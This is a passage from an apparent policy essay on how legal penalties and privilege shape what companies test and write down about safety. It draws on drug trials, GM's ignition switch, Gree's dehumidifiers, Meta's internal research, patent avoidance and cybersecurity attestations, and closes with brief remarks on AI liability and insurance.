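Even when the FDA sees every trial, doctors and patients may not. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Publishing favourable findings and withholding unfavourable ones is called selective reporting.

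A federal law passed in 2007 requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, usually within a year of collecting the main data. It originally allowed fines of $10,000 a day, an amount that has since risen with inflation. A company applying for a drug's approval must also certify that it has complied with the posting rules, and knowingly making a false certification is illegal.

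Compliance has been poor. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported on 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. The FDA had not fined anybody. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. An earlier study of European trials by the same group found an even larger gap, with companies reporting results for 68% of the trials that were due and non-commercial sponsors for 11%. Companies have more money at stake in an unfavourable result, so concealment cannot be the main reason for most of the missing results. Many universities probably had nobody whose job was to post them.

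Public rules seem to change what sponsors report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart and lung trials that the US government funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit in the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Researchers in the later period had to register their trials in advance, so they could no longer choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. Better standard treatments might also explain part of the fall, because they make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

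There is much less evidence on whether compulsory publication changed the number of trials. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov grew after 2007, but the law that made publication compulsory also required more trials to register, so registrations would have risen even if companies had run no more trials. The law is also a weak test of whether penalties for concealment discourage testing, since a sponsor who didn't expect to be fined had little reason to cancel a trial.

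### Why drug companies keep testing

Drug companies run expensive trials despite all these penalties because they cannot sell a new drug without them, whereas the developer in the worked example lost nothing by skipping the virus test. Testing is therefore worthwhile for a drug company even if there is a good chance of a bad result that it must disclose. The FDA also reviews the plans for human trials before they begin and can examine the data afterwards, which makes it difficult to pass off a weak trial as a strong one.

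This protection weakens after approval. The company can already sell the drug, so it needs another reason to run a further trial, such as a possible new use. Merck ran a trial to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In 2004 the trial showed that the drug increased heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits. Without the trial, Merck might have gone on selling Vioxx for years. A developer that can release an AI model without a regulator's approval is in a similar position from the start.

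Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to study a serious risk after approval, which restores some of the pressure to test. But the agency first needs a reason to suspect the risk, and that reason often comes from the reports that companies send late. The problem is greater for medical devices, most of which reach the market on the basis of laboratory data or limited trials, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for regulators to look for harm themselves in data from routine medical care, which a manufacturer cannot delay by leaving its own reports unread.

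## What staff may write down: General Motors, Gree and Meta

Drug companies must keep their records of side effects, but in most other industries managers have more control over what staff write about a product's dangers. A written warning can help a company fix a problem, but it can also be used in court to prove that the company knew. General Motors, the appliance importer Gree USA and the social media company Meta all got into legal trouble over dangers that some of their people knew about, but only Gree's executives received prison sentences.

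### General Motors' list of words

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, which stalled the engine and meant the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switch to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. GM took 11 years to deal with the switch, although carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days of deciding that a car has a safety defect.

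In 2008 GM gave its engineers a training presentation on how to write about possible safety problems. According to The Hill's *GM to staff*, GM wanted them to avoid 69 words and phrases, including "deathtrap" and "widowmaker". CNNMoney (2014) reports that GM also discouraged comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". GM preferred plain descriptions, for example that windscreen wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes.

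Much of this was sensible. An engineer can reproduce a fault from a description of the wipers, but not from the phrase "engineering screw-up". However, the list also covered ordinary words, for which GM suggested substitutes:

| Discouraged | Suggested |
|---|---|
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Problem | Issue, condition or matter |

A carmaker must report a fault if it is a "defect" and concerns "safety". An engineer who writes that a switch "does not perform to design" has recorded the fault, but a colleague reading the note is less likely to realise that GM may have to report it. David Friedman, NHTSA's acting head, criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need (NHTSA, 2014).

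GM was worried about publicity as well as lawsuits. In one slide, it noted that recalls and NHTSA investigations were making headlines every week, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*. In another, it told engineers to ask themselves how they would react if a major newspaper reported what they had written. GM said in 2014 that its culture had changed, and pointed to a new programme encouraging staff to speak up about safety.

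The training cannot explain the early years of the delay. In November 2004, more than three years before the training, engineers had already presented two committees with proposed fixes for the switch, and neither committee acted.

### What Valukas found

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, so he was not fully independent. But his team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. In a severe report, he blamed incompetence and neglect rather than a cover-up.

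According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, Valukas described staff as reluctant to put safety concerns in writing. Some told him they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. This belief seems to have spread informally among staff rather than as a written rule, which makes it harder for a company to withdraw than a training slide.

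Knowledge of the problem was scattered:

- **The switch's designer.** Ray DeGiorgio approved a switch that did not meet GM's specifications and later secretly replaced it with a better one, as Fortune (2014) recounts. He kept the old part number, so nothing in the records told investigators that newer cars had a different switch.
- **Engineers.** They knew that the cars stalled, but generally did not regard this as a safety problem because they thought a driver could still steer to the roadside. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) quotes Valukas on this point.
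- **Company lawyers.** They failed to heed warnings that GM could have to pay punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014).
- **Top managers.** Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, and other senior officials knew few details.

Valukas could not identify who had made the decisions. "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility," he wrote, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The people with the power to order a recall knew the least, so a penalty for officers who knowingly stay silent would have been hard to apply at the top of GM.

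Fear of lawsuits is only part of the explanation. Valukas also found heavy pressure to keep costs down, departments that did not share information, and managers who nodded at a plan and then did nothing. If engineers believed a stall was harmless, they would have classified it as a minor fault even if they had no fear of lawsuits.

The threat of lawsuits may have made GM's staff write less, but litigation also helped to expose the defect. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer compared the old switch with the new one, which GM's investigators had never done, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

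NHTSA had looked at airbag failures in Cobalts in 2007 and 2010. Both times it decided it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the Department of Transportation. Clearer records inside GM would have helped NHTSA only if someone had passed them on to the agency.

### GM's penalty and its promises

In May 2014 GM signed a consent order, a binding settlement with NHTSA, in which it admitted breaking the law by failing to report the defect in time. It paid $35 million, then the maximum fine. Its revenue the year before was about $155 billion.

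Under the order, GM agreed to improve its training on documentation, encourage discussion of safety and enforce its ban on retaliating against employees who report problems, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims*. It also had to meet NHTSA regularly about recalls. Friedman complained that GM's team had met on 17 December 2013 without agreeing to report the defect, and had not met again until 31 January.

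GM issued more than 80 recalls in 2014, covering about 30 million vehicles. So many recalls suggest that GM had delayed acting on other problems and that pressure led it to disclose them. But the order came at the same time as congressional hearings, front-page coverage and a new chief executive, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges, and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers. That admission is hard to reconcile with Valukas's finding that there was no cover-up. Prosecutors charged no individuals, though GM itself dismissed 15 employees.

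### Gree's burning dehumidifiers

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers most household goods. A manufacturer, importer or seller must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, within 24 hours if it has information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that is unsure normally has up to 10 days to investigate first. It can report a product without admitting a defect.

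For civil fines, the Act treats people as knowing whatever they would have learned by taking due care, so a company cannot protect itself by leaving complaints unread. Prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction must prove that the failure to report was knowing and willful, and they can charge directors, officers and agents personally.

Federal prosecutors first convicted executives of failing to report a product defect promptly in a case over dehumidifiers that Gree USA imported from China. Charley Loh was Gree USA's chief executive, Simon Chu was its chief administrative officer, and each owned part of the company. A customer had filmed a burning unit by July 2012, according to Mondaq. The two men kept selling the machines and waited at least six months after learning of the defect to report it. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*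 refers to more than 450 reported fires.

A grand jury indicted Chu and Loh in March 2019. In November 2023 a trial jury in Los Angeles convicted both of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40, with fines of $5,000 and $12,000 and three years of supervision after release. Prosecutors had wanted up to 10 years, and the defence had asked for probation. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley (2025). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

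The companies received no comparable punishment because a company cannot be imprisoned. Gree USA pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000. Its Chinese parent made a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets the agreed terms. The group agreed to pay $91 million in all. Courthouse News reports that a defence lawyer called this a two-tiered justice system because the parent escaped conviction while the two Americans went to prison.

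Fischer said the men had stayed silent because they put their own finances above consumers' safety. As part-owners, they shared in the profits from every machine they sold. A fine on the company would also have cost them money, but prison was the only penalty they could not share with other owners.

### What one prosecution can deter

When Loh and Chu kept quiet, no executive had ever been convicted for failing to report under the Act, so they had little reason to expect prison. Their silence is therefore not evidence that the threat of prison fails to deter. After the verdict, Hoehn-Saric (2023) told companies in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Verdicts in Gree Dehumidifier Case* that the CPSC would pursue individuals as well as corporations.

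Executives now have a stronger reason to report known hazards, but one prosecution is too little evidence to tell whether they do. Finding out would require comparing how many companies reported, and how quickly, before and after the verdict. Even a rise in reports could be over-reporting, as in drug trials. Executives may also discount a threat that took almost 13 years to reach the first two defendants.

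They may also doubt that it will happen again. In April 2026 another importer, Royal Sovereign, received an $8 million criminal fine for willfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners. Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026) lists only the company as a defendant.

The criminal offence could also give an executive who has seen two odd complaints a reason not to order an engineering test. Skipping the test would not have kept a dehumidifier importer ignorant for long, because customers complain when their homes catch fire. But an AI developer that skips the virus test may get no warning until someone misuses the model.

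### Project Mercury

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers to study how its products affected users. Their work became evidence in lawsuits accusing the company of misleading consumers and designing products carelessly. The researchers signed no safety attestation, and the lawsuits concern liability in general rather than penalties for false attestations, but they show what can happen to a company that investigates harm and keeps the results.

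In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that American school districts cite in a lawsuit. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. One researcher privately wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's conduct.

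Meta says it stopped the study because the method failed. According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it did not overcome them. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may report feeling better only because they expect to.

The objection is serious, since nobody can give people a placebo version of leaving Facebook. But it applies to almost every study of this type, and a company that wanted an answer could have tried a longer study or a different design. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran a much larger experiment. They paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks and found a small improvement in their mood. So the pilot's result may have been roughly right, and Meta was willing to take part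 in at least one study of the same question.

The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. That answer could have been honest if Meta sincerely thought the pilot worthless, but it was misleading if Meta thought the results sound, and stopping the work early left that question open.

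### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality products. They were among six current and former employees who had made disclosures. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accuses Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users. Both witnesses said lawyers monitored researchers and colleagues edited or destroyed reports, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. Savage said Meta told her not to study what kinds of harm children were suffering.

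Sattizahn's most specific allegation concerned an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy described sexual propositions from strangers on Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's allegations, according to PBS News (2025).

Meta called the claims nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that any deletion of data about young children would have been to comply with privacy laws. Such laws restrict what a company can keep about a child without a parent's consent, but they would have allowed Meta to record the substance of what the boy said without identifying him.

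The count of 180 studies is also largely inconclusive. A company can approve many studies and still avoid the one most likely to go badly, and the total doesn't show what lawyers removed from the reports.

Fear of leaks probably mattered as well as fear of lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal research on teenagers to journalists and Congress. Meta tightened its rules on sensitive research about six weeks after she testified, according to The Washington Post's account of the whistleblowers' documents. Staff were told they could reduce the risk by involving lawyers in a study or by wording its findings more vaguely. Vaguer wording is hedging, though in internal research rather than a public report. Sattizahn and Savage blamed profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025).

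### When lawyers advise researchers

Involving lawyers can help because legal privilege lets a company keep certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from an opponent. Companies use privilege for other bad news too, including reports on data breaches. One limit is the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or hide a crime or fraud.

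In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court applied this exception to Meta. The District was suing the company over harm to young users and wanted four documents. Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research specifically to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Meta replied that the discussions were routine and appropriate. It also said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

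Williams needed only probable cause to apply the exception, so she did not find that Meta had committed fraud. But in January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's ruling, but only because any error was not "clear and indisputable", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

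The Chamber, a business lobby, had argued in court that her approach threatens ordinary advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits. That concern is reasonable, because a lawyer who tells a researcher to cut an unsupported claim also limits the company's liability. But if privilege covered all such advice, a company could send every worrying study through its lawyers and decide later which findings to keep. Researchers may also stop proposing the kinds of projects that lawyers object to.

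### The trials of 2026

Meta faced several trials in 2026, all against the company rather than its executives:

| Case | Outcome | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| One user's lawsuit, Los Angeles | In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and set damages at $6 million, including $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta | The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July |
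| New Mexico, child safety | In March a jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million | Meta said it would appeal the jury's verdict |
| States' federal lawsuit, California | In August Meta settled the claims of 47 states for up to $17 billion | The deal ended the trial before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's expected testimony |

After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). It also argues that the claims try to get around free speech protections and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what users post. In October, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case, according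 to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026).

New Mexico's child safety case against Meta comes closest to a false-statement penalty. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and had used "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children. For each of these two kinds of violation, it counted 37,500 young users and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). State law allows this penalty only for willful violations, so the state needed evidence of what Meta knew.

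Meta's own staff supplied much of the evidence. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cited at least six internal documents or messages in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In 2019, employees tested Instagram's recommendations and reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". A 2022 presentation included an estimate that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

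Attorney General Raúl Torrez said Meta's executives had ignored employees' warnings and lied about what they knew. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it works hard to keep people safe and is clear about the difficulty of finding and removing bad actors. Its experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought their analysis was too narrow, given the evidence as a whole. He also found Meta's published safety reports inadequate. One witness had explained that the reports measured how well Meta detected problems, rather than how often users experienced them.

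Willful deception would have been harder to prove against a company that had never studied the question, and other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed. But ignorance would not have protected Meta completely. Biedscheid also relied on state health surveys, advisories from the US Surgeon General, outside experts, and the testimony of teachers and a psychiatrist who treats local children. Earlier leaks and lawsuits also did not stop Meta's research altogether, since two of the presentations he cited date from 2022 and 2023, after Haugen's disclosures.

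Biedscheid also ordered Meta to keep open the tools that let outside researchers study its platforms. For five years, university oversight boards will decide which researchers qualify and which studies have merit. Meta can therefore no longer reject an outside study because it dislikes what the researchers might find, but it still decides what its own staff investigate.

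## Software security: signed compliance statements and privileged breach reports

General Motors and Meta ran into trouble over what their staff wrote, but technology companies have also worried about their engineers reading patents. A patent is a public description of an invention, and a company that copies the invention by accident still owes damages. An American court can triple those damages if the infringement was willful. Willfulness normally requires knowing about the patent, so if an engineer has read it, the patent's owner can use that as evidence in a later lawsuit.

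From 1983, federal courts also expected a company that knew of a patent to take care not to infringe it, which usually meant paying a lawyer for an opinion. Many companies decided it was cheaper not to know about patents. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, wrote in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that lawyers in the technology industries commonly told engineers not to read them.

Surveys suggest that avoidance was common but not universal. In Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's 2003 survey of corporate patent managers, about two-thirds disagreed that their company always searched for patents before starting a research project. Some may have been avoiding knowledge, but searches are also expensive, and software patents are numerous and often vague. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette found in 2012 that 64% of the nanotechnology researchers she surveyed had read patents. They may expect to learn more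 from patents than programmers do.

Before *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), a patent infringer could avoid extra damages by presenting a reasonable defence at trial, even one that its lawyers had thought of years after the copying. In *Halo*, the Supreme Court rejected this test, and Chief Justice John Roberts told courts to look at what the infringer knew when it acted. Justice Stephen Breyer added that knowing about a patent is not enough by itself for extra damages. In 2011, Congress had already barred patent owners from using a company's failure to get legal advice as proof of willfulness.

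*Halo* therefore left companies with a reason not to read patents, though a ban on reading them is also risky. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas let a patent owner argue that such a ban was itself willful blindness, although other judges have disagreed.

Patent law is a nearly pure test of what happens when a penalty depends on knowledge, because patents are already published and free to read. Some companies still chose not to read them. The virus test would also take a developer three weeks.

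### New York's annual certificate

Security rules more often require companies to look for problems and then sign a statement. Since 2018, banks, insurers and other firms licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services have had to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity regulation. The regulation requires most of them to assess their risks and test their systems. It also requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) in many situations.

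In the original certificate, the board or a senior officer certified compliance to the best of their knowledge. The form had no space for a partial answer, so a firm that found a gap had to fix it before the deadline, sign falsely, or file nothing and attract attention.

In November 2023 the Department added another option. A firm can now certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance must list the sections it failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign. A firm that certifies compliance must have records that demonstrate it and keep them for five years.

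Being able to acknowledge a gap makes finding one less risky for the signers, because they no longer have to choose between lying and not filing the form. But acknowledgement isn't a safe harbour, since the Department can still penalise the violations a firm lists. Officers therefore have more reason to look for gaps if they expect leniency than if they expect a fine.

The requirement to hold records also makes it harder to sign on trust. An officer who had heard of no problems could honestly sign the old form to the best of her knowledge, but to sign the new one she needs evidence that the controls worked.

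The Department has penalised several firms for false or improper certificates:

| Firm | Penalty | What the Department found |
|---|---|---|
| National Securities, a brokerage | $3 million, 2021 | It certified compliance for 2019 without having fully introduced multi-factor authentication |
| Carnival, a cruise company licensed to sell insurance | $5 million, 2022 | It certified compliance for several years despite gaps in its security |
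| Robinhood Crypto, a trading firm | $30 million, 2022 | It certified compliance for 2019 despite weaknesses in its security programme; much of the case concerned money laundering controls |

The firms paid these penalties, not the people who signed. The first two cases followed security breaches, while the Robinhood case grew out of a routine examination. An examiner can catch a false certificate even if no hacker has attacked the firm, which is why a much smaller fine was enough in the worked example.

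### The federal software form

The federal government tried requiring signed compliance statements for the software it buys. After hackers got into several agencies through a SolarWinds product, President Joe Biden ordered new security standards in 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the final attestation form in March 2024.

A software company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. The signer attested that the company built its software in secure environments, made an effort to check the components it used, ran tools to find vulnerabilities, and had a process for fixing them. The form warned that willfully giving false information could break the general federal law on false statements.

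The form required signers to attest to the company's practices, not to the safety of its software. Finding a flaw therefore did not make the statement false, but failing to run the tools did. A company that couldn't attest to every practice could submit a plan for closing the gaps, and an agency could seek permission to keep using the product. This design gave companies less reason to avoid testing than a promise of safety would have, but both a quick scan and a thorough one count as running the tools.

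Agencies began collecting the forms in mid-2024. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of real security. Agencies can still ask for the form. The requirement didn't last long enough to show whether signing made companies test more.

The Justice Department has more experience with false security claims by military contractors. It uses the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth.

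MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, told the Defense Department in January 2021 that it scored 104 on a security scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. The company did not correct its figure until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

The consultant's work gave the government a date from which MORSECORP undoubtedly knew its score was wrong. A contractor that hired no consultant would have left no such date, though reporting a near-perfect score without checking it might well count as reckless. MORSECORP could also have avoided most of the trouble by correcting the score as soon as it received the consultant's findings.

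### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two cases persuaded many security chiefs that they could be personally liable. In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had taken its data, which covered 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the FTC ten days before the hackers made contact.

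Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber told the FTC a year later, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025.

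The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding a breach, not for failing to prevent one. Security chiefs could respond by reporting breaches promptly and making sure the company's lawyers and top executives know about them. The case gave them little reason to stop looking for intruders, since Sullivan learned of the breach from the hackers.

The case against Tim Brown was more worrying for people who write down problems. SolarWinds had a security statement on its website describing strong password rules and strict limits on who could use its systems. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, its security chief, for misleading investors. It cited internal presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had warned of serious weaknesses. It also alleged that Brown had signed sub-certifications that more senior executives relied on.

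In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He held that general statements in press releases and podcasts about the company's commitment to security were too vague for investors to rely on, and that its risk warnings were adequate. He also rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls. But he let the fraud claims over the website statement proceed, because the statement made specific assertions that the internal warnings appeared to contradict.

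The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years as a defendant. Neither he nor the company paid a penalty. The ruling also encouraged hedging, because the court let the SEC sue over the company's detailed claims but not its vague ones. A company could protect itself by making its detailed claims accurate or by deleting them.

Surveys suggest that such cases affected security chiefs, though security vendors paid for most of the research. In a 2024 survey for one vendor, BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. Another vendor, Fastly, reported in 2025 that 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the past year because of concern about such liability. The changes included giving security chiefs a larger part in board decisions.

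Splunk, another security vendor, found in a 2025 survey that 21% of security chiefs had felt pressure not to report a compliance problem. Vendors benefit from alarming figures, and a "policy change" may just be a new insurance clause. The surveys don't show whether security chiefs ran more tests or put fewer results in writing.

### Investigations without reports

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides better evidence on written records, from a study of what happens after a breach. It draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators, forensic investigators (who work out how hackers got in and what they took) and others. The interviewees included lawyers from 70% of the law firms, and investigators from 65% of the security firms, that worked with more than two major cyber insurers.

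When a company suspects a breach, it often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators so that legal privilege will cover their work. This doesn't always succeed. After hackers stole data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank had not shown that the report would have been any different without the threat of a lawsuit. It had also hired Mandiant before the breach and circulated the report among its managers and technical staff.

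The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute over a breach of its own systems. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the court found that Clark Hill had hired its consultant for security expertise rather than legal advice.

Lawyers responded by making sure there was less to hand over. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer had commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and in at most about 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

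The missing reports tended to be the ones companies most needed. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when a company had strong security and suffered a breach anyway, and less willing when its defences were very poor or a lawsuit was likely. Anyone studying the reports that exist would therefore overestimate companies' security, just as readers of the published antidepressant trials overestimated how well the drugs worked.

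Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers objected especially to written recommendations, because if an investigator listed nine repairs and the company made only three, a later victim could cite the other six against it.

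### What happens to the repairs

The investigators thought that these habits made companies less secure. Some repairs are too detailed to explain aloud, and one investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow. When staff leave, their successors have no report to check which repairs remain. Technical staff also lose a document they could have used to persuade managers to pay for better security.

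Lawyers' control also slowed some investigations. To strengthen the claim to privilege, lawyers often preferred to hire investigators who had never worked for the company, but these investigators had to learn its network during an attack. Some lawyers kept strategic discussions to a small group and asked the employees who knew the systems best to leave a call once they had answered questions. One investigator said evidence could disappear while he waited for a lawyer to pass on a request.

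Others outside the company learned little. Insurers almost never received investigators' written findings and relied on phone calls with lawyers, which some insurers found confused or inaccurate. One regulator had largely stopped asking for reports because there often weren't any, though he could usually establish without one whether a company had broken the law.

Many lawyers thought this did little harm, because spoken advice was enough or a lawyer's memo could summarise the repairs. Some also complained that investigators padded their recommendations to sell more services, and that early theories about a breach were often wrong. In one case a chief executive blamed an infected computer belonging to the head of IT, but timestamps showed that the breach had begun earlier. An email recording the chief executive's first guess could have misled a jury.

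The study has limits that bear on this disagreement. It relied on what people said about their work, and did not compare later breaches at companies with and without written reports. It also left out companies' in-house lawyers. The investigators had a commercial interest in writing more reports, and the lawyers had one in staying in charge. But the lawyers themselves described the practice of not writing reports, so that part of the evidence is hard to dismiss.

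Privilege rarely covers tests done before a breach, but most interviewees doubted that companies tested less as a result, because the benefit of finding a weakness before hackers do far outweighs the legal risk. Lawyers did tone down some of the results, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment as a draft. The threat of lawsuits therefore seems to have changed what companies wrote about their weaknesses much more than whether they looked for them.

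### The case for privilege

Privilege can encourage inquiry as well as conceal its results. Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* argues that a company needs legal advice after a breach, and that its lawyers can't give any unless technical experts explain the facts. The experts have a reason to be less frank if an opponent can read everything they write. One lawyer in the interview study made the same point about tests before a breach: a company needs candour to improve its security, but a candid assessment is a roadmap for people who want to sue.

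The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has proposed a separate privilege for cybersecurity work that would apply even without a lawyer in charge. It would cover both preparing for attacks and responding to them, though a court could still order disclosure if an opponent had a substantial need for the information and no other way to get it. JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* questions whether cybersecurity deserves special treatment, since companies are also unsure what privilege protects in many other fields.

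Schwarcz and colleagues favour a narrower privilege that begins only after a breach. They see too little evidence that fear of disclosure stops companies from testing their security before a breach, and worry that a broader privilege would let companies hide their ordinary security records. Under their proposal, a company could share its investigation with insurers and regulators without losing protection, but would have to disclose standard forensic evidence, which victims could use in court. Without this disclosure requirement, the proposal would mostly help companies that had neglected their security.

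Payment card companies already require something similar. After a breach involving card data, a certified investigator must examine what happened and send the findings to the card industry's council, even if the breached company would prefer not to have a report.

### From hacked networks to AI models

Schwarcz and Wolff have since applied these lessons to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They argue that if lawmakers make AI companies liable for harm, the companies will buy insurance, and insurers will then help decide which precautions are worth taking. Cyber insurers did this badly. They relied on questionnaires that could establish whether a company used encryption but not whether it used it well, and they set prices mostly by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same premium.

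An insurer that cannot judge safety can still reduce what it pays in lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, suggest that AI insurers might bring in lawyers or demand symbolic safeguards without making the systems safer. They prefer rules that require companies to report risks and incidents, and also call for compulsory audits and tests.

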